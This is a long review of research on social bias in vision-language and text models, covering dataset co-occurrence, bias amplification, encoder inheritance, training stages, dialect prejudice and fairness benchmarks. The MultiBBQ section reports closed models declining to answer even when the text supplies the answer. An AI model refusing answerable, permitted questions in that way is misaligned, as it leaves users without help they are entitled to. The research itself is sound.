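Girrbach and colleagues summarise the results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias is linearly predictable from co-occurrence. This percentage describes differences between words, so it doesn't mean that 64% of the bias in "nurse" comes from the data and 36% from the model. R² also doesn't measure the size of the bias, because a model that exactly doubled every imbalance in its data would still have an R² of 1.

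The unexplained variance has several possible sources. A word with only 100 usable captions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which lowers R² even if the model reproduces the data accurately. A word that seldom appears with women may also be linked to them indirectly, because it often appears with other words that do. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only one to three points to R², so simple non-linearity isn't the main reason.

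This correlation doesn't establish that co-occurrence is the cause. Words that appear mostly with women differ from other words in many ways, including the clothes, settings and adjectives that go with them, and CLIP could be picking up any of these. Shared labelling errors could also strengthen the correlation for Stable Diffusion, because InternVL3-2B, one of the models that helped to label the training images, also labelled the generated ones. Separating these possibilities requires changing the co-occurrences and retraining the model, which Girrbach and colleagues left to future work. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who aren't White.

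Word-by-word counts predict bias less well in some kinds of model. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models, which have to choose a grammatical gender for words that describe people. Both the training data and the models leaned masculine overall, but none of the models closely followed the data's pattern for individual terms. They seem to have learned a general masculine default.

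### Do models exaggerate their data?

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it in Stable Diffusion for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared these with training images whose captions named the occupation:

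amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Much of the apparent amplification came from reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what readers would assume. The prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the training captions did. Captions included a gender word for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the data are women. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men would then have captions without a gender word, so women would make up about 10% of the pictures captioned simply "mechanic". A model that copied the data perfectly would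 draw 10% women for the prompt "mechanic" and appear to have amplified the bias by 10 points. For engineers, women made up 10% of the training images whose captions had no gender word, and 10% of the images the model produced.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages. The figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions used | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
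|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

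The 0.68 figure makes the model look better than it should. When a caption specifies a woman, Stable Diffusion nearly always draws one, so many of these cases test only whether it follows instructions. The 2.05 figure is more informative. Some amplification also remained with the short prompts, at 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" even after both adjustments. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain this remainder, but guidance may account for some of it, given what Kim and colleagues found.

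There is also evidence of amplification in image generators that work without prompts. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained such generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. Deeper networks produced a larger majority of sixes. A shallow network with nearly as many parameters as a deep one behaved like the other shallow networks, so depth, rather than size, seems to matter. Mismatched captions can't explain this result, but a dataset of two digits is far less varied than web data.

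Researchers disagree partly about what to compare a model with. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used labour statistics and found that the image generator Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance of US occupations by 43.81%. Roos and colleagues object that comparisons with the real world can't show whether a model amplified the skew in its training data or copied data that was already more skewed than the workforce. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to change the data or the sampling settings, but much less to someone who asks for a picture of an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. For closed models, labour statistics are often the only baseline outsiders have.

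### Retraining on changed data

Researchers have since tested for causation by changing the training data and repeating the training, though in text models and CLIP rather than in multimodal large language models. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, a language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. The team found occupations for which an early version did better with the stereotyped pronoun than with the other one. They then took the stretch of training data used just before that version and swapped the gender of the stereotyped pronouns in every document that mentioned those occupations. They repeated that stretch of training with the edited documents and compared the result with a rerun on the originals.

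The accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank, but didn't disappear, in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, for both male- and female-stereotyped occupations. The stretches of training were short, at 500 and 150 steps, so the models kept what they had learned earlier.

A similar experiment on facts suggests that direct co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy on such facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either name.

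In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small text models from scratch on about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the collection 59% larger. Models trained on this larger collection were clearly less biased. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the effect came from balancing the genders rather than from adding text.

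Trhlik and colleagues also removed all the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the total. This reduced bias significantly, while removing an equal number of harmless sentences didn't have the same effect. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases. The tests measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, which is different from measuring how a large model treats its users.

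The closest experiment to the models in question is an older one. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. Some used the original data, and others used a version balanced to have equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. Balancing reduced both CLIP's general preference for "man" over "woman" on unrelated images and its links between gender and occupations, but it didn't remove either bias.

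Stereotypes may survive balancing partly through related objects. Even if half of the pilots in the data are women, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break these links by also balancing gender against a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the model's general preference for "man", but it gave worse results than simple balancing on the links between gender and occupation, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

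The two biases also responded differently to timing. The general preference depended heavily on the data the model was trained on last, so balanced data in the final 10% of training was enough to change it a great deal. The links with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came at the beginning or the end.

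## Does bias in one component carry over to systems built on it?

Developers often reuse existing encoders, as Tencent did for Youtu-VL 2.0. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* that the CLIP-type models they studied had been downloaded over 50 million times. If an encoder passes its biases on to everything built on it, correcting the encoder could improve many products, and all of their developers could learn about the biases from one audit. If later training overwrites those biases, developers have to test each finished product. The evidence so far suggests that CLIP's biases carry over directly to image search, but much less predictably to systems that write captions or answer questions.

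### Image and text search

Ghate and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP (B-32 and L-14) and BLIP-2, another widely reused image-text model. They used 1,000 face images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. For each image, they calculated a score that compares its average similarity to 25 positive words with its average similarity to 25 negative ones. Girrbach and colleagues used a similar score to link words with men or women.

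They then used the same image as a search query. The model ranked about 20,000 words, each placed in a sentence such as "This is the word happy", and they averaged human ratings of how pleasant the top 500 words were. Within each group, they calculated a rank correlation between the two measures. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

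The correlation averaged 0.81 for this test and 0.78 for the reverse test, which used group names to retrieve pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The overall figure of 0.83 covers 114 analyses, including controls that tested, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four bias experiments alone average about 0.82.

A high correlation is partly built into this design, because the search ranks sentences by the same similarities that the bias measure averages. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation still varies considerably between groups. When group names were the queries, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. The team suggests the lower values may reflect how rarely those men appear in the data. The correlation was also stronger in the larger CLIP model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

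On the bias measure, the models associated Black women and Black men with the most negative words and Asian women with the most positive. The correlations don't show which groups fare worst because they compare images within a group. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not fully establish causality, and they didn't try to trace the biases to the training data or the architecture.

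### Captions and answers

Captioning systems don't use CLIP's similarities directly, and joining CLIP to a language model requires further training. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased CLIP produces a more biased system after this training. They started with 29 CLIP models and picked ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connector, with identical data and settings.

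The team then made 28 comparisons between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system, using several measures for gender, skin tone, age and ethnicity. Some measured whether the model performs equally well on different groups, and others whether it links a group with particular words or answers. The strongest correlation was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. Its p-value was 0.06, so even this result missed the usual threshold for significance, and most of the other correlations were weak. Building on a CLIP model that performed better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably produce a system with the same bias.

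This doesn't rule out a link. With ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The comparison also detects only differences between encoders. If all ten CLIPs had learned to associate nurses with women, every system could have inherited the association, and the correlation would still be close to zero.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the frozen language model. Every connector has to work with the same Phi-3, so the ten systems become more alike. To test this, they recorded which images each system represents as similar and compared the results across systems. Average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. This fits the explanation, but nearly identical representations can still differ in the few details that matter for bias, and the systems can also converge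 on a biased result.

Ramos and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Russakovsky, who found that inherited bias affects a fine-tuned image model mainly when the fine-tuning data is scarce or biased. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on a few hundred pictures may therefore keep more of CLIP's bias than one fine-tuned on a million.

### One encoder, several levels of bias

An encoder doesn't have a single level of bias, which is part of the difficulty. Ramos and colleagues sorted 4,614 pictures of people into clusters that the 29 CLIP models represented in similar ways. Five clusters were large enough to study: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking and guitars. For each cluster, the team measured how evenly a model matched captions to pictures of different groups of people.

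The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full set had the highest on the guitar pictures. The models ranked in roughly the same order as on the full set only for the watermarked photographs, with correlations of 0.59 for gender and 0.56 for skin tone. For the other clusters, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a cluster could contain as few as 100 images. Even so, a developer of a sports-photo archive can't choose the fairest encoder from an overall score.

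The two studies are compatible. Both found measurable social bias in CLIP models, but Ghate and colleagues limited their claim to tasks that use the model without further training. Ghate and colleagues also compared images within one model, whereas Ramos and colleagues compared models with each other. An audit of CLIP is therefore a reasonable guide to bias in a photo search engine that uses it unchanged, but a poor substitute for testing a chat assistant built on it.

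Images can change the decisions of an assistant built from a vision encoder and a language model. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared how Llama 3.2 chose between people when it was given pictures and when it was not. Adding pictures made the model choose people identified as British, Scottish, European or Hispanic more often, and people identified as Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese or Pakistani less often. The paper attributes this to the vision component. The comparison shows that bias enters with the image, but not whether it was already in the encoder or arose when developers joined the encoder to the language model.

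### What later training does to inherited bias

The language model has its own biases, which developers try to reduce through instruction training and reinforcement learning. Most of the detailed evidence on whether this works comes from text-only models, because few multimodal developers release versions of their models from each stage of training.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 saved versions of open text models. They measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence with the opposite description, for example one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this preference formed within the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed almost level through instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning.

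The team also added noise to the models' internal representation of the word for the group, which weakened the preference, then restored one internal state at a time to find which ones brought it back. States copied from a model before instruction training restored the preference in the instruction-trained version about as well as that version's own states did, and the reverse was also true. Instruction training had left the underlying associations largely intact. Its effect on the strength of the preference was small and inconsistent. For professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

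These are probabilities of prepared sentences, not answers to users, and a model can keep an association without expressing it when asked. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found this in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When asked directly whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before the later training and 8.13% afterwards. In an indirect task, the model assigned the words "black" and "white" to items such as "wallet" and "revolver". Random assignment would score 50%. The model's score rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, so by this measure the later training made the bias worse.

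Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the indirect task, so its safeguards against racial bias don't take effect. When they inserted internal states associated with race into a smaller Llama 3, its score on the indirect task fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model is processing colours, some of the headline 91.4% may come from the ordinary use of black for gloomy or sinister things rather than from racial bias. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, which clearly refer to people, the score was only 38.5%.

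Later training can also add new patterns. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction training, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to 76%, but from 2% to only 6%. Carpenters and mechanics therefore remained overwhelmingly male, while most other occupations had a larger share of women in the stories than in the US workforce.

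The instruction data doesn't explain the change. It contains 7.7% more female words than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations appear in it mainly in connection with men. The first increase may come partly from the prompts, since the pretrained model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The increase between the later versions, which all received the same kind of prompt, was much smaller.

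Gadhia and colleagues found another new difference when they did specify gender. The pretrained model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Later training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, so the stories about men ended up more varied.

Multimodal models show a similar mixture. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open models and found that they reproduced real gender imbalances in occupations, but attributed more skills and positive traits to women than to men. The paper examined only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced either pattern.

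### The models that do the scoring

Reward models, which score open-ended answers in reinforcement learning, can also be biased. They usually start as language models and are then trained to predict what people prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models more strongly favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based models leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love".

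The difference was already present in the pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models on identical human preferences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. About 100,000 removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Qwen. The experiment shows that human feedback doesn't fully replace what the reward model learned earlier, although the preference it measured, for "freedom" over "love", isn't a social bias.

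*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured social bias and found that leading reward models favoured text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but text that repeats stereotypes about gender and professions. These tendencies can cancel out when averaged, so a reward model with an average bias near zero may still train a language model to contradict some stereotypes and repeat others.

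### Safeguards learned from text

Reduced bias in text doesn't always carry over to images. *Melange* (2026) took questions from BBQ, a text test of social bias, and moved the information about people into generated images. Many of these questions don't give enough information to answer, so the model should decline to choose. Using images lowered the fairness score by 0.291 on average. The models identified the relevant attributes 90–95% of the time, so poor recognition doesn't explain the drop. When they gave a biased answer, it matched the human stereotype about three times in four.

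*Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in educational settings. Bias was negligible when the model received written descriptions of students, but biases related to race, economic status and health reappeared when it received pictures. The paper suggests that images bypass safeguards that developers trained on text. According to *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026), training on images can also create a problem, because a model's tendency to rely on text instead of the image grows mainly during visual instruction training.

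### When models produce the training data

Bias can also pass between models that share no components, if one is trained on the other's output. That output may be rewritten captions, like the Qwen Team's, or generated pictures, which web crawlers now collect along with photographs.

The nurse example shows how this could build up. Squaring the learned probabilities before sampling turned 70% women into 84%. If each new model does the same and trains only on the previous one's output, the share of women rises to 97% and then 99.9%. If half of every new training set comes from the original data, the share in the training data settles at about 83%. If the models sample without sharpening the probabilities, the share stays at 70% on average. Feedback therefore doesn't always amplify a bias, and fresh human data can limit the effect.

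In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) measured how one round of training on generated images affects bias. They used Stable Diffusion to make a new picture for each of 2.8 million captions, then trained CLIP models with 0% to 100% of the original pictures replaced, in steps of 20 percentage points. As the generated share grew, the gap in search accuracy between age groups widened, the gender gap narrowed and the skin-tone gap stayed the same. About half of the results had no clear trend.

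The effects on captioning were also mixed. The team measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from generated captions than from human ones, after removing words that revealed it. For ClipCap, this score rose from 1.1 with real pictures to 3.1 with generated pictures. For a second captioning system, it was 2.2 with both.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why bias didn't grow more consistently. The original pictures were already heavily skewed, with about ten lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one in a labelled sample, so generated pictures may have made little difference. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which could have kept the new models from learning to tell men from women. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so blurring may no longer limit bias in this way.

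The best measurements of repeated training on a model's own output come from text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which served as training data for the next round. In one version it continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it worked from three complete examples. The team also varied whether each round continued training the same model or restarted from the base model. The gap score in the table summarises how much the model's recognition of professions differs between men and women, and a higher score is worse.

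| Training between rounds | Source of new text | Before | Round 1 | Highest | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the same model | Real openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continues the same model | Three examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Restarts from the base model | Real openings | 13.18 | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarts from the base model | Three examples | 13.18 | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

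The gap grew in the first round every time, but not steadily after that. In the second row, it ended almost where it began, while the model's accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%. Results on other tests were also mixed. In the first row, the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred was slightly lower after five rounds than at the start.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of a deteriorating model appear. The first round supports this, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed while the gender gap widened. But by the fifth round in the first row, the MMLU score had fallen from 42 to 32. The model became better at predicting its training text, but more and more of that text was its own output, so the improvement is little evidence of quality. A developer who monitored only this prediction measure would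 have missed both the wider gender gap and the loss of knowledge.

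## Which people and places do the models misjudge or serve badly?

A biased model can harm people in two main ways. It may judge someone by a stereotype, for example by assuming that the older of two job applicants can't use a computer. It may also make more mistakes about people and places that seldom appear in its training data, such as failing to recognise a charcoal stove in a kitchen in Togo. Researchers test for stereotypes by changing a person's apparent group, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the model's answer changes. They test for unequal accuracy by comparing how often the model is wrong about each group.

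### Dialect

Some of the clearest evidence of stereotyped judgement comes from text models. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and translated each into standard American English ("I be so happy" became "I am so happy"). They put both versions into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

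The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with the dialect resembled those that participants in a 1933 study chose for African Americans. The older models' adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When the team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

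The percentages don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on one tweet and the averages include small models from 2019 that nobody would use for legal advice. The difference between the dialects is more informative, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with added noise, and concluded that a general penalty on dialects or non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

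Training with human feedback improved the associations the models gave when asked directly about African Americans, but not their associations with African American English. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the direct associations rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which isn't a significant change. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The team's explanation is that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but don't check for prejudice about dialect.

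Newer models still tend to correct the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all six rated standard English as the more likely continuation even when a text began in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them rated "I'm going to stay in my room" as more likely than "Imma stay in my room". The test measures how likely a model rates each wording, so it doesn't show whether current models judge the speakers as harshly as GPT-4 did. The dialect also makes up only between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which adds that filters remove it disproportionately.

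### Age and gender

Women and men in the US workforce are about the same age, but women look younger than men online. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube for *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025). The most reliable figures are for celebrities, whose ages are public. Among them, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb images and 3.3 years younger in the Wikipedia images.

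The team compared Google's images of occupations with the US census by industry, because the census has no figures that combine age, gender and occupation. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but younger than men in the images. Written text shows a similar pattern. The more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a social role with men, the more strongly it also associated that role with old age (correlation 0.87).

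In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, write 20 résumés for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names, or 34,560 in total. The 16 female and 16 male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age group they suggest. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the women were 1.3 years younger than the men.

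The model then gave each résumé a score out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 20 years that comes to 0.8 points, which would matter only between applicants with close scores. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. The model had also written the résumés itself, so an older man may have scored higher than an older woman because the model had already given him a better career.

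### Changing only the person in the picture

Stereotypes are harder to test with photographs, because pictures of different people usually also differ in clothes, lighting and background. One solution is to match the two people in everything except the attribute being tested. *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired portraits of men and women of the same age and race, then asked three open models for "the spatial location of the nurse" or of another worker. For about nine in ten occupations, the models tended to choose the gender more common in that job in the US. However, the portraits didn't show anyone's job, so a model that followed the instruction had to guess.

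Many newer tests let the model decline to answer. They build on BBQ, a text test of 58,492 questions from which *Melange* took its questions. As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes, each BBQ question has two forms and three possible answers, one of which is "unknown". In the ambiguous form, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated form adds the missing information, which may contradict a stereotype.

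*Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiBBQ, a visual test adapted from BBQ questions about gender, race, religion and age. In one example, a man and a woman visit a counsellor, and the question asks which of them wants to quit science and engineering. The model may get the picture alone or with a neutral description. In the disambiguated version, the description adds that the woman is good at science and that the man struggled with mathematics and wants to change subject.

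The team took several precautions:

- **Shortcuts.** If an ambiguous description mentioned "the man" and "the woman", a model could recognise a typical bias question and answer "unknown" without using the picture. The descriptions and answers therefore refer to "the person on the left" and "the person on the right".
- **Contamination.** A model may have seen the original BBQ questions and answers during training. New pictures and reworded text make it less likely that the model can simply recall the answer.
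- **Other differences between people.** The team generated the pictures with AI, so it could vary one attribute and keep the others constant. In a gender question, for example, both people have the same apparent race, religion and age.

MultiBBQ uses two measures:

Fairness Score = fair answers ÷ all answers

Bias Score = stereotyped answers ÷ all answers

A fair answer is "unknown" for an ambiguous question and the correct person for a disambiguated one. The Bias Score counts stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions and to disambiguated questions where the stereotype is wrong. BBQ's original bias scores ignore "unknown" answers, so a few other answers can make a model look very biased even if it almost always answers "unknown". Random guessing gives 33.33% on both new measures.

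The table shows results for six of the 28 models. The overall Fairness Score is the harmonic mean of the three separate scores, so it stays close to the lowest one.

| Model | Fairness, picture only | Fairness, neutral text added | Fairness, answer in the text | Overall fairness | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.65% | 99.39% | 24.51% | 49.19% | 4.48% |
| GPT-5 | 98.04% | 99.51% | 38.29% | 64.71% | 3.53% |
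| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.81% | 94.15% | 85.85% | 90.14% | 6.37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.05% | 90.61% | 90.98% | 88.79% | 6.84% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.71% | 72.07% | 94.15% | 75.09% | 15.76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6.00% | 9.02% | 80.85% | 10.36% | 43.54% |

Chen and colleagues describe four failure modes, and the table illustrates one of them. Closed models, especially OpenAI's, almost always decline to answer when they should, but they often also decline when the text contains the answer. Many open models have the opposite problem. LLaVA-1.6-13B, for example, usually picks the right person when it has enough information, but also picks someone when it doesn't.

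The refusals are concentrated in questions about race and religion, where GPT-5 had Fairness Scores of 53% and 32%, compared with about 87% on both gender and age. If the text says that "the Muslim person" confessed to a crime, the model has to decide which of the two people pictured looks Muslim. A model that won't guess religion from appearance loses marks, although many people would think it right not to guess. GPT-5 correctly answered 88% of the disambiguated questions in the text version of BBQ, according to OpenAI figures listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The question sets differ, but this suggests that GPT-5 can reason against a stereotype and that its low score with pictures comes largely from refusing to classify people.

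Adding noise to the images also reduced the overall Fairness Score of the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 12.2%, but changing their brightness, contrast, compression or size made less than 1% difference for most models. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, lowered the score of LLaVA-1.6-7B by 5.8%.

The evidence for another failure mode, bias amplification, is weaker. Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with blank images to measure the bias of the language model alone. Models that were fairer with blank images were generally also fairer with photographs, but most were less fair with photographs than without them. The team concludes that adding vision amplifies bias. However, the ambiguous descriptions don't mention anyone's group, so a blank image leaves the model with no information about group to base a stereotype on. The photographs may only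 trigger stereotypes the language model already had.

The drop in fairness that *Melange* found is better evidence, because its text version names the groups. But that version uses the original BBQ questions, so contamination may have inflated the text scores and widened the gap.

Simple remedies are unreliable. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering raised its overall Fairness Score from 49.19% to 81.37%, but the same prompt lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 73.54% to 67.26%. An instruction to avoid stereotypes helped most open models but lowered GPT-5's score, perhaps because it made the model refuse even more often.

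The results don't seem to depend on the use of generated pictures. When the team used real photographs instead, the models' overall Fairness Scores correlated at 0.98 with the original scores. But the closed models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe their developers' current products.

### Artificial questions and refusals

Few users ask an assistant the kind of question BBQ contains, such as which of two strangers planted a bomb. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that BBQ's questions come from templates, which may not capture the variety of natural language, and that they reflect American culture. A model may recognise such questions and treat them more carefully than an ordinary request, or it may follow an odd instruction that a person would challenge.

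A low bias score can also be meaningless. Fuyu-8B, an older open model, scored 33.42% for fairness and 33.60% for bias on MultiBBQ, almost exactly what random guessing would give. A model that guesses at random picks stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers about equally often, so it looks neutral on a measure that only compares the two. *Beyond Bias Scores* calls this problem "vacuous neutrality".

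Refusals cause a similar difficulty because every question in *Melange* is ambiguous, so a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect fairness score. Models that recognised the people about equally well declined to choose at very different rates, such as 8% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Scores also change with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gave the text version of BBQ to a Qwen3 model with 22 prompt combinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, bias in ambiguous questions about disability ranged from 0.008 to 0.150. The same model could therefore show almost no bias or a clear bias on the same questions, depending on the prompt, so a small difference between two models on such a test means little.

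The direction of the models' errors is a more reliable result because refusals don't affect it. When the models in *Melange* chose someone instead of declining, they picked the person who fit the stereotype 85% of the time with text and 73% with pictures. Random guessing would give about 50%. The pattern is easy to miss because half of the questions ask about something bad and half about something good, which changes who fits the stereotype. An analysis that ignored this put the overall figure at 49.6% instead of 77%.

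*Melange* and MultiBBQ both found that open models tend to be less fair about age than about race, and *Melange* found similarly low scores for physical appearance. In the experiment with 22 prompt combinations, the bias score for age never fell below 0.164.

The résumé experiment avoids both objections, because writing a résumé is a normal request that the model had no reason to refuse. The dialect experiment is more artificial, but refusals can't explain why the same model gave different probabilities to the same adjectives. Neither experiment measures how often real applicants or defendants lose out.

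### Household objects

These objections apply less to accuracy tests, because they usually have a correct answer. The longest-running example uses Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjusting for local prices.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, on photographs from richer and poorer households. All six were substantially less accurate for the poorer households. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found the same problem in CLIP, whose accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income households than for high-income ones.

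Missing training data is only one possible reason that models struggle to recognise objects in poorer homes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) found that objects with the same label look more varied in these homes, which makes them harder to recognise. For example, a stove in a rich household is nearly always a metal appliance, while in a poor one it may be a clay hearth, a gas ring or three stones around a fire.

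The labels are also partly at fault. Dollar Street's photographers looked for the same list of items in every home, so a straw mat can have the label "bed" and a clay pot the label "refrigerator". A model that correctly identifies the mat is then marked wrong. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, found that on average 38% of the images for a topic showed something other than the object named in the label. They identified the objects mainly with AI models, which may misread unfamiliar things, so the percentage is approximate.

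The team then replaced object names with descriptions of their function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This reduced CLIP's gap between high and low incomes by a median of 6 percentage points. The names therefore caused some of the gap, but changing them didn't remove it.

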